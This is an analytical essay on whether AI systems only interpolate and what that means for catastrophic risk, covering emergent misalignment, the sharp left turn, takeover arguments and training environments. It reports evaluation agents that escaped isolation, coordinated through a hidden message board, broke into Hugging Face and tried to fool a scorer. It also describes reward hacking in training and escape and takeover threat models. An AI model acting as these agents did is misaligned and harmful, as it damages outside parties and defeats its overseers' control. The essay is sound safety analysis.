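According to the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining to represent many kinds of writers, or personas, because this helps it predict text. A confidence trickster and a family doctor, for example, continue the same sentence differently. Training on bad advice then strengthens a malicious persona, because that one change makes all the bad answers more likely at once. The persona also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

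Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a small number of active features, chosen from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning, picked out 1,000 features that had become more active, and tested each by steering. To steer a model, researchers replace its activity h at one layer with

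h′ = h + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the push. If making α positive causes misalignment in a normal model, and making it negative reduces misalignment in a misaligned one, then the feature probably helps cause the behaviour.

Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Explicit references to a persona, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" character, also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

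Vetter and colleagues got similar results in their open models. Steering a single feature in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning. As a check, they steered 50 randomly chosen features in each of three models, and these almost never caused coherent misalignment. But only about a fifth of the features they had selected as promising worked, and those that did were not all representations of the same character. On one prompt, three features in Gemma 2 produced megalomania, strict rules about gender and calls for mass mobilization.

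The evidence that steering works is strong, but it is less clear that a persona explains every case. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found similar misalignment directions in separately trained models, but *An Emergent Mirage* finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures. Steering also shows only that a direction can produce the behaviour, and fine-tuning may sometimes produce it in a different way. Vetter and colleagues found that suppressing the strongest feature in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably fix the fine-tuned models.

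### Did the behaviour leave the training data?

The disposition carried over to subjects far from the fine-tuning data. For example, the bad answers about car maintenance never mentioned robbing banks. The models also remained fluent and understood the questions, so this looks more like goal misgeneralization than a network breaking down on unfamiliar input. The removal of earlier safety training can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had that training.

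After narrow training, the model's behaviour was still close to material in its pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. They used an open collection of documents as a stand-in because the models' real pretraining data are not public. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied across questions and that a model's activity before the narrow training could predict where it would appear. They also found moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on training prompts and on test prompts. The network may therefore represent questions similarly even when they look unrelated to people.

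I think this second description is better supported, but one result complicates it. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the villain stories themselves did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Models may learn the villain character in pretraining, but the fine-tuning examples apparently have to put the model in the villain's role, or at least have some feature of model-written text that the stories lack.

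If so, emergent misalignment is interpolation, in that the model recombines what training provided. This is consistent with the first premise, but it makes the behaviour no less harmful and it weakens the second premise. The web contains many descriptions of people who deceive, steal and seize power, and plenty of fiction in which machines do. One of the features that Vetter and colleagues suppressed in Gemma 3 was labelled "AI Colonization Briefing". Stories about takeovers put the motive and the character in the training data, even though they don't teach a model how to carry one out.

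### Bad answers or a sustained aim

Most of these experiments graded single answers to questions such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. An answer that expresses a desire for world domination is not a step towards it, and might be role-play. Even in the worst case in the table, only about a third of the answers were misaligned, and different samples from one model need not favour the same outcome. This looks more like a change in how often the model answers as a certain kind of character than the steady pursuit of one goal.

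The deception and oversight sabotage that followed reward hacking come closer to goal pursuit, since they could serve a definite end, such as getting a high score without being caught. Researchers could test whether a misaligned model has a sustained aim by giving it a job that takes many hours and offers several ways to do harm. If the model worked towards the same harmful outcome by different routes in repeated runs, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal than even a large number of villainous answers. Something a little like this test happened by accident in July 2026.

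### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a secret piece of data by exploiting a known flaw in a program. According to the instructions, other methods would fail. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents were supposed to work in isolation without internet access, but some found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

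Three outside investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly.

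About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. Many of the agents also had tasks that were probably impossible. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

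METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and about 60 were there mainly to understand it. About 30 others mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help but hoped to find something useful.

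Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

The agents kept working together for several days. The main board began late on July 8, the break-in started on July 11, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. When one agent was running low on its allowance of computation, it passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger allowance, which then directed hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but could help the group. The agents also duplicated work, quarreled over shared files and were confident in theories that turned out to be wrong. But because they kept a common record, other agents could correct some of those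 mistakes. That matters for the argument about random errors on long tasks, which depends on errors accumulating uncorrected.

Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They spent most of their time on this problem, although METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted those answers and passed. They pursued the same aim for days despite being badly mistaken about their situation, which suggests that the third premise requires less competence than it first appears to.

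METR's account warrants some caution. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. They took no payment for the assessment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. The counts of participants are probably more reliable than the classifications of motive.

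### Whose goal it was

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI's longer technical report also calls them a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluations. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit particular flaws, while the agents worked towards a passing score by any means they could find. This mismatch closely resembles goal misgeneralization.

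The incident is weaker evidence that the agents had a lasting ambition of their own. They were trying to pass an assigned test, and some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Their conduct also depended heavily on the setting. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the software and instructions from its products. If the agents had a stable goal, their conduct should not have changed so much, unless the instructions were the only reason they behaved well.

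### How new the situation was

A defender of the interpolation view can find much support in OpenAI's own analysis, because training had already rewarded similar conduct. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to read the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent took control of its computer to change the time on a social media post, because the tools provided could not do it. Such probing increased during at least one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

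The message board also had some precedent in training, where agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. The research model trained during that period. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalization from training with an official collaboration tool, and that reward then strengthened it. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so there is no outside check on this account.

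Yet OpenAI also says the board took the models outside their typical training distribution, because agents with independent tasks were collaborating through an unintended channel. The scale was probably also unfamiliar. The agents developed rules for assigning work, vetoing risky actions and proving who had written a message. They also found previously unknown security flaws, so no training example could have contained the exact solution.

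The situation was therefore new as a whole but familiar in many of its parts. If handling it counts as interpolation, the first premise can still be true, but then interpolating from ordinary training data was enough for a coordinated attack on a real company. A defender of the view could no longer rely on the absence of successful takeovers from training data. If the situation was instead beyond the data, these agents were competent outside their data, and the first premise is wrong about them.

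The objection still has some force for events much larger than this one, especially where people notice and fight back. The agents often worked around automatic blocks, but they had little experience of human opponents. When Hugging Face cut off access, two of the agents that METR quotes decided to wait, one because it thought the service was overloaded. They adapted poorly, but this was hardly a fair test. A large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the group had shut them down, and none of the attack's eleven main coordinators was still running when Hugging Face locked the agents out.

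## Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

According to the interpolation objection, a network's skills fail first in unfamiliar situations. Nate Soares (2022) argued the opposite in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicting that a capable enough system will keep its skills far outside its training distribution but lose its alignment there. People usually shorten this to "capabilities generalize further than alignment".

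### The sharp left turn

Soares expects some developer to eventually train a system that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, which would let it threaten the whole world more or less alone. The system probably wouldn't need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without first being selected over generations for skill at rocket engineering.

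He then argues that training easily produces general skill. A system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from very different tasks, because the same logic underlies them all. Those lessons are useful for almost any goal, so Soares treats the system's goal as a free parameter. He thinks nothing comparably strong pulls that goal towards what the developers want. He also argues that, because of instrumental convergence, growing skill would undermine the restraints the developers had trained into the system.

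Soares illustrates this with a fictional developer called OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives stated in English, answer moral questions correctly, let certain characters remove it from a game, and avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. It also learns not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. Then it becomes much more capable, in what Soares calls a "sharp left turn". It still avoids wishful thinking, which would hurt it whatever its goals, but it no longer accepts being shut down, because that would get in the way of almost any goal.

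Training may never have instilled the right goal in a system, though the slogan that capabilities generalize further than alignment can suggest that the system had that goal and then lost it. Suppose an assistant told the truth only because its raters checked. It never had a commitment to honesty that it could lose when the checks stopped, and the goal it did have may have carried over perfectly.

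### Feedback on skills and on goals

A 2026 version of the argument explains more fully why a model might correct flaws in its skills but not in its goals. Suppose training leaves a model with the habit of starting the answer to every logarithm problem with the digit 2. When the model designs a bridge, its calculations will conflict, and a competent model will trace the error and fix it. Suppose training also leaves the model with a desire to make users depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but no calculation fails because of it, and whether the model tries to remove it depends on what else the model wants.

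Developers' mistakes also harm alignment more than capabilities. If they accidentally train a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it still learns a great deal. But if their raters reward flattery when the developers meant to reward honesty, the model may become more skilful and acquire the wrong aim.

One reply is that goals get feedback too, because developers penalize dishonesty and retrain models that misbehave, though people can correct only what they notice. A better reply is that the argument exaggerates how reliably the world corrects skills. A mistaken belief gets corrected only if the system acts on it, learns that it failed and can try again. An agent could improve its programming through thousands of failed tests and still know little about how a government would respond to an attempted takeover, where it might get only one try.

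### The analogy with human evolution

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at spreading one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and in their environment both habits helped to spread their genes. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand genetic fitness and could have pursued it deliberately, but they invented condoms instead. Meanwhile, their skills carried over so well that they built machines that fly faster and carry more than any animal.

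Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, replies that the analogy compares the wrong things. Selection acts on the genome, which is like a network's training code because it sets up the learning process and the rewards. A person's values are more like a network's parameters, since they develop through learning during that person's life. Each modern human is therefore a new training run in the modern environment, rather than a system that trained in the ancestral environment and then entered the modern one. People who eat ice cream find it rewarding and come to want more of it, as we should expect from a learner.

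Pope concludes that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because developers often don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards. He also notes that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them value it. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope gives a separate explanation for the human leap in skill. He assumes that a brain updates twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. In other animals, he says, all that learning is lost when the individual dies. If human culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times faster than through evolution. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable gain available, since developers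 already use most of their computing power for learning. He concludes that nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting AI progress.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent. A commenter on Pope's essay also pointed out that human capabilities jumped again when farming societies arose, long after culture began, which Pope's mechanism doesn't obviously explain.

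Pope seems right that evolution is not an example of a trained system failing in deployment. The analogy still shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce capable minds that want something else. The same could happen with AI, but the analogy doesn't show that this is likely. It is also weak evidence against the interpolation view, because people acquired their new skills by learning throughout their lives, whereas a network's parameters usually stay fixed after training.

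### The case that alignment carries further

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. A reward model, the network that scores a system's behaviour during training, is often just a small addition to a large language model. Millidge thinks language models learn about human values almost as a by-product of their training, because people write so much about those values.

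He also notes that caution is easier for judgement than for skill. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, which will usually be safe, but no similar rule will produce a working bridge if the system is unsure how to build one.

The claim about judging has some experimental support. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that an evaluator trained on easier maths problems could effectively score proposed solutions to harder ones. But maths is a favourable case for Millidge because its problems have definite answers.

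It is much less clear whether a system that judges well will also want the right things. A con artist, for example, may understand exactly what a victim values without caring about it. Soares had already argued that a model's ability to answer moral questions is not much evidence about how hard alignment is. Millidge himself says he doesn't fully understand how training instils values.

He also warns that a system trained directly to maximize a reward model's scores might find flaws in the reward model. This can happen even if the reward model is very accurate on ordinary cases. Suppose it correctly rejects 99% of bad plans and its mistakes are independent. If a system tries 500 bad plans, there is a 99.3% chance that the reward model will accept at least one.

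Pope is optimistic for a different reason. He lists eight alignment techniques, including RLHF, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways to balance a model's size against its amount of training data. He doesn't expect any advance to catastrophically interfere with any technique, and he suggests testing this on randomly chosen pairs. But this claim is about whether developers' methods will work on their next model, and it could be true even if each model stopped behaving well in unfamiliar situations.

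Pope is more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the feedback could make them drift from human values, though he thinks developers can manage the risk. He also expects an AI to struggle to become competent in a new domain without gathering data from it. This is close to the objection's first premise, but Pope uses it to argue that sudden jumps in general ability are unlikely, not that a misaligned system would be harmless.

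### When a system changes its own concepts

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will do without supervision. He is most concerned about systems that generate ideas, keep the good ones and build on them, as human mathematicians do. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes thought the models publicly available when he wrote could not do this to any significant degree. After training, they could accumulate ideas only within the limited text they were working on.

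Millidge's argument is most convincing when a system's concepts stay the same. Someone can oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one. Similarly, a model that has learned people's preferences might apply them to technologies nobody knows how to build yet.

But a system that keeps learning may change the concepts that its goals depend on. Byrnes imagines a designer who created humans to spread their genes and returns 100,000 years later to find that people have replaced their DNA with a molecule that prevents cancer. The designer might be pleased or horrified, depending on whether the original goal was about DNA in particular or something broader, and either goal could have led to the same design for early humans. Similarly, if an AI trained to respect people's consent learned to make simulated copies of people, its training might not determine whether it should ask the copies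 for consent too.

If people take part in every step, they can say what they want as each new option appears. A system working alone would have to decide for itself. Byrnes expects developers to build such autonomous systems eventually, and he is mostly pessimistic about whether the systems' good motives would last as new options appeared. He adds that the behaviour of existing models cannot settle this, because they have not been through such a change.

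Byrnes's description of existing models is less accurate now. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not change their parameters, but their shared record allowed a limited form of the cumulative learning that he thought was missing.

Developers might prepare systems for unfamiliar decisions by training them on more varied ones. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests including choices about whether to evade human control and how to run the world if given the chance. It warns that this could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) studies the related worry that text about malicious AI could teach models to expect AIs to behave maliciously, and so make them misaligned.

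### The interpolation view as a third position

On the interpolation view, Soares and Millidge are both wrong about sufficiently unfamiliar situations, because neither skills nor good conduct will carry over to them. *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?* considers whether today's models are friendly partly because they generalize badly, and proposes comparing how models that generalize to different degrees respond to alignment training. If the models that generalized better turned out to be less friendly, improvements in capability would gradually remove the protection that the interpolation view seems to offer.

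Suppose a firm trains an agent to buy office supplies and to ask a manager before it exceeds the budget. The firm then moves the agent to unfamiliar purchasing software that doesn't enforce the budget. The four possibilities predict different behaviour:

| What carries over | Closest view | What the agent does | An earlier finding that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Pope | Buys the right supplies and asks before overspending | InstructGPT followed instructions in French |
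| Only capabilities | Soares | Uses the software well but overspends without asking | CoinRun agents avoided obstacles but ignored the coin |
| Only alignment | Millidge, in an extreme form | Cannot use the software, so tells the manager and buys nothing | Kang and colleagues' networks became more cautious on unfamiliar inputs |
| Neither | Interpolation | Places garbled orders and asks permission haphazardly | A navigation agent got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down |

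These findings don't support one general rule. The agent that got stuck kept its skills when a different change led it to follow a bot to the wrong places, so the same network can fall in different rows of the table depending on what changes. Emergent misalignment fits the table less well, because the final round of training encouraged bad answers instead of leaving the goal ambiguous.

The evidence for the last row is also incomplete. The stuck agent had clearly lost its skills, but we can't tell from its behaviour whether it still had the intended goal. To show that neither carried over, a researcher would have to test the two separately, for instance by giving the purchasing agent a tool that operates the software for it and checking whether it still asks permission.

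It is also hard to tell whether the large improvements in AI since 2022 count against Soares's view. He expected that most of the evidence that could give advance warning had already appeared, so people who were sceptical in 2022 would probably remain so until it was too late. He said he might change his mind if systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't specify the thresholds.

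### A common scale for skills and aims

To say that capabilities generalize "further" than alignment, we need a way to compare the two. Suppose that after the move, the share of orders the purchasing agent fills correctly falls from 100% to 90%, and so does the share of cases where it asks permission when it should. The drops are equal, but the firm might barely notice a few wrong orders, while one enormous unauthorized purchase could bankrupt it. The result also depends on which skill we choose, since reading invoices may generalize much better than negotiating prices.

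One solution would be to measure both losses by how much they reduce the reward the developers intended. Let B be the best achievable score in the new situation, H the agent's score with the light tuning or prompting that Shah and colleagues' definition allows, and A its score without that help. Then

B − A = (B − H) + (H − A)

If B is the best score, H is the agent's score with help, and A is its score without help, then B − H is roughly the loss due to missing skill, and H − A is the loss due to the wrong aim. For example, if the best score is 100 and the agent gets 80 with help and 30 without it, it loses 20 points to missing skill and 50 to the wrong aim. Researchers could make the environment gradually stranger and see which loss grows first.

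The measure has several problems. Tuning might teach the agent new skills as well as redirect its existing ones, and a capable agent might hide its abilities. If the agent has lost all its skill, H and A will both be close to zero, so the measure will show almost no loss from the agent's aims, even if those aims are terrible.

No accepted scale seems to cover both skills and aims. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* comes fairly close by using the same levels of difficulty for judging solutions and for producing them, but judging solutions is still a skill. Any such scale also needs someone who can tell whether the system did well. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, but ensuring good behaviour in situations that nobody can check is harder.

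## Whether catastrophic risk requires goals pursued outside the training distribution

The objection's second premise is that a catastrophe would put an AI in an unfamiliar situation, at least where the harm comes from the AI's own goals. If it wouldn't, how far the AI's skills and aims carry over to such situations matters less. Four of five much-discussed routes to catastrophe don't depend on an AI pursuing its own goal in a situation unlike its training. The fifth is takeover by a system with goals it learned by accident, and even there it is hard to say how unfamiliar the situation would be.

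### Four routes without a takeover

In deliberate misuse, people supply the goal. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give cyberattacks and new biological weapons as examples. An attacker could ask a model to find a flaw in some software, write code that exploits it and draft an email that tricks the victim into running it. Each request resembles work that models do in training. The attacker can also notice mistakes and ask again, so the model doesn't have to stay coherent over the whole operation. If networks only interpolate, a model may add little to what an expert could find anyway, but most would-be attackers are not experts, and known weapons can kill a great many people.

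A badly specified reward could also do great harm in familiar conditions. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano observes that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, and much less well for goals such as helping the voter work out what is true. He expects machine learning to widen that gap. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and end up suppressing them and hiding its own failures. People would correct the measures for a while, until that work became so complex that they handed it to AI as well. These systems pursue what their developers rewarded, and developers can keep retraining them on the latest figures, so the harm doesn't require inputs from outside the training distribution.

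Grace doubts that such errors have to be large. She compares learning human values to learning what faces look like. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but an image generator trained on photographs hardly ever does, and a system that learned values from plenty of examples might learn them about as accurately. The comparison seems fair for values that show up clearly in data. Christiano's examples are harder, because police records include only reported crimes.

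Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence in which no AI has to seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI can do the work more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose out to firms that don't, and a state that lives off taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the laws and opinions that might have slowed the change. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but have less and less say. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of risk as unintentional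 and not caused by any single agent or event.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in such scenarios only make things worse. In his view, the scenarios treat technology as the driving force and leave out organized resistance. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to wear it down. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but he expects major social conflict instead. This dispute is about how societies react, and neither side's argument requires an AI with goals of its own. Poor generalization would slow the process, because firms would still need people for unusual cases, but it wouldn't protect the many people whose work is mostly routine.

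Incompetent failure is the one route to catastrophe that the first premise makes more likely. Christiano describes a cascade that begins when a war, natural disaster or cyberattack upsets a few automated systems. Their failures change the conditions that other systems face, taking those systems further from their training distribution until they fail too. Suppose a country depends on 20 automated systems, and each has a 1% chance of failing on an ordinary day, independently of the rest. The chance that at least ten fail on the same day is less than one in 100 trillion. If a shock takes all 20 outside their training data, and each then has a 50% chance of failing, still independently, the chance that at least ten fail is about 59%.

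Some of the systems in Christiano's story also seek influence. He says this is the key difference from an ordinary accident, because people probably couldn't get rid of these systems afterwards. Without them, the survivors could presumably rebuild. Jedlička also makes his complaint about one-sided feedback against a similar scenario, in which moderate harms from AI weaken society until it collapses. The complaint is stronger against this scenario than against a slow loss of influence, because people notice a power cut and demand a backup, but they may not notice that they are losing influence.

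### Takeover, and why nobody can safely rehearse it

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a six-premise version of the takeover argument. Like Ngo and colleagues, he uses instrumental convergence to explain why a system with unintended goals would seek power.

Grace replies that useful systems may never act this way. An AI could make strategic plans to keep a supermarket chain profitable, much as a human manager would, without trying to control the world for the chain's benefit. Its goals might also be short-term, like those of someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess and so doesn't stop to accumulate resources. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that takeover is plausible but disputes the claim that it is more than 98% likely. These critics mostly ask whether a system would try to take over,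 while the interpolation objection is about whether it could do so competently, which depends on how different the situation would be from training.

In a later essay on giving AIs safe motivations, Carlsmith explains why the training data has to leave out situations where a system could really seize power. The only direct test of whether it would do so is to give it a real opportunity, and if it succeeds, developers can't try again. So they have to train and test it where it can't do serious harm, and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to the first situation where it can. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". The problem also gets harder as systems improve, because a system that is good enough at hacking may be dangerous to run even for a test.

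Developers could fake the opportunity, but a capable system might detect the fake, and some fakes are much harder to produce than to detect. Carlsmith lists a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has found, as one of the situations unavailable for testing. If a developer made up two factors for a simulation, the model could multiply them and see that the product was wrong. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that an AI that is safe to test doesn't correctly believe it has a realistic option of killing everyone, while the AI that matters does.

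The opportunity may not come all at once, however. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) distinguishes a single AI that could take over alone from a group that could do so by coordinating, and from many AIs that seek power separately and together leave people with none. For example, one agent might escape from a lab and copy itself onto servers in one country, and another might later do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. Neither would be in a position to take over the world, so each might be doing something quite close to its ordinary work. The second premise is much weaker for a takeover of this kind. (Carlsmith adds that if the escapes were spread over a long period, people would have more time to notice and contain each one.)

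### Whether the novelty affects competence

Carlsmith's argument guarantees only that the first real opportunity will differ from training in being real. That difference may hardly affect whether a system has the skills to use the opportunity. A command that opens an account on a realistic simulated server will also open one on a real server of the same kind, whatever the consequences. Developers already train models heavily on programming, persuasive writing and planning. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes how training on a wide range of tasks could produce a general planner able to solve novel problems. But it assumes that developers are trying to produce one, so it doesn't show how far present methods get.

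Carlsmith uses a deliberately silly example to show that some kinds of novelty matter little. Suppose an AI never meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, during training. Its developers train it not to press a button that is always available and would give it more computing power. They could also leave fans of three other teams out of training, check that the AI still ignores the button when it meets them, and then be fairly confident that it would do the same with Dolphins fans. Carlsmith is asking about good behaviour, but the reasoning also applies to competence. An AI that can persuade fans of the other teams can probably persuade a Dolphins fan.

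He warns that the analogy may not hold for real power, which could change an AI's behaviour in ways that no safe test reveals. The corresponding worry about competence is weaker, because a real opportunity gives a misaligned system a new reason to act but doesn't make it worse at programming.

But a takeover attempt would probably be unfamiliar in other ways. People would organize against it, and the system would have to combine its skills over a long period while predicting how governments would respond to something that had never happened. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had little practice at any of this. A defender of the second premise should rely on differences like these, because the absence of a real takeover from the training data is weak evidence that a system lacks the skills for one.

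### Widening the training distribution

Developers can reduce these differences because they choose what to train on. *SPADE* (2026) describes a growing consensus that the next advance in training agents will come from more environments rather than better algorithms. An environment is a setting, such as a simulated online shop, where an agent can act, observe the results and receive a reward.

*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build 1,000 environments, at a cost of about $57 per hundred. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, the model proposed services such as shopping and travel, then wrote ten tasks for each. It also wrote a database for each service's records and the tools an agent could use to read or change them. When generated code crashed, the researchers' software sent the model the error message so that it could fix the code.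 After each attempt at a task, a program compared the database with its earlier state, and a language model used the comparison to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

*CompoWorld* (2026) gets further variety by combining existing services. There are 19,600 ways to choose three services from 50. Training on synthetic problems can also work better than training on collected ones. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a small language model on 25,000 real programming contest problems and another on 20,000 synthetic problems of four different kinds. The second copy generalized better to maths tests, which neither had trained on.

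After release, developers can continue training their agents on records of the agents' work. If an agent keeps misreading one kind of invoice, they can add those invoices to the next round. This resembles the remedy from the work on imitation learning, in which the learner trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to. *Agent-World* (2026) automates a similar cycle by finding an agent's weaknesses and training it on new tasks that target them, although the tasks are synthetic and don't come from customers' work. Deployment data can't include a situation until it has happened, so it does little to prepare a system for something that can happen only once.

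If these methods work, an agent trained in thousands of shops, banks and offices could handle a new one by interpolating between those it knew. The first premise, that networks only interpolate, would still be true, but the second would be false for more and more of the situations where an agent could do serious harm.

### How much variety buys

Training a model in a single environment improves its performance little in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small language models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. A model with 3 billion parameters raised its score in a simulated web shop from 15.3 to 87.9, but gained only 6.3 points on average in the other four environments. When a model with 7 billion parameters trained in a grid world, its web shop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Models generalized much better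 to harder tasks in a familiar environment. When the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

These results support the first premise for agents with narrow training. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) also supports it, noting that agents' performance often collapses when an environment's rules change. But Xi and colleagues also found that training on several environments improved overall results. In *Agent World Model*, training on ten environments made agents worse, but training on 100 improved them, and training on 526 improved them more. *Agent-World* reports that as the number of environments rose from zero to about 2,000, the average score on tasks from three benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with diminishing returns.

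The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that gains are log-linear in the number of environments, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 would help about as much as going from 10 to 20. The survey also says the gains level off quickly if the environments are too similar. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns between 50 and 85 environments, but this is weaker evidence because the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before.

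*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped agents more in a simulated science laboratory than training in a more realistic household did. How much information an environment contained and how much planning it required mattered more than realism or similar wording. If that holds for larger models, training wouldn't have to resemble a dangerous situation to prepare a system for it.

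*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found much broader transfer in a related skill, predicting how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. After reinforcement learning on command-line sessions alone, a model's score rose by 14.2 points on those sessions, 11.8 on search, 11.5 on software engineering and 5.0 on a common protocol that connects models to tools. The model only had to predict responses, and its earlier general training may have prepared it well. Still, an agent that can predict what its actions will do in unfamiliar software has much of what it needs to plan there.

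None of these experiments shows how much variety helps a frontier developer, which can use larger models and far more computation. The environments also leave out some kinds of variety. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) points out that synthetic environments are often idealized, unlike real ones. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers often vary the tasks and environments but keep the same harness.

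### Rare, long and consequential situations

A defender of the second premise can accept all this and reply that developers mostly add training data that is easy to collect, such as data from short tasks. In a test of the *Agent World Model* environments, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 8.5 steps per task. Carlsmith notes that developers may be unable to collect enough examples of tasks that take many months or need extremely expensive infrastructure. Running more copies in parallel doesn't fully solve this. If a task takes three months and the model learns only from completed attempts, developers can fit in four rounds of learning a year, compared with more than 50,000 for a ten-minute task.

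A simulation can shorten the wait for examples of rare events, but only if it is accurate, and nobody has much data on how a government would respond to an AI seizing power. Developers can deliberately include more examples of rare events only if they have thought of those events. The small transformers that failed on extremely rare wave frequencies show how badly a network can do when examples are scarce.

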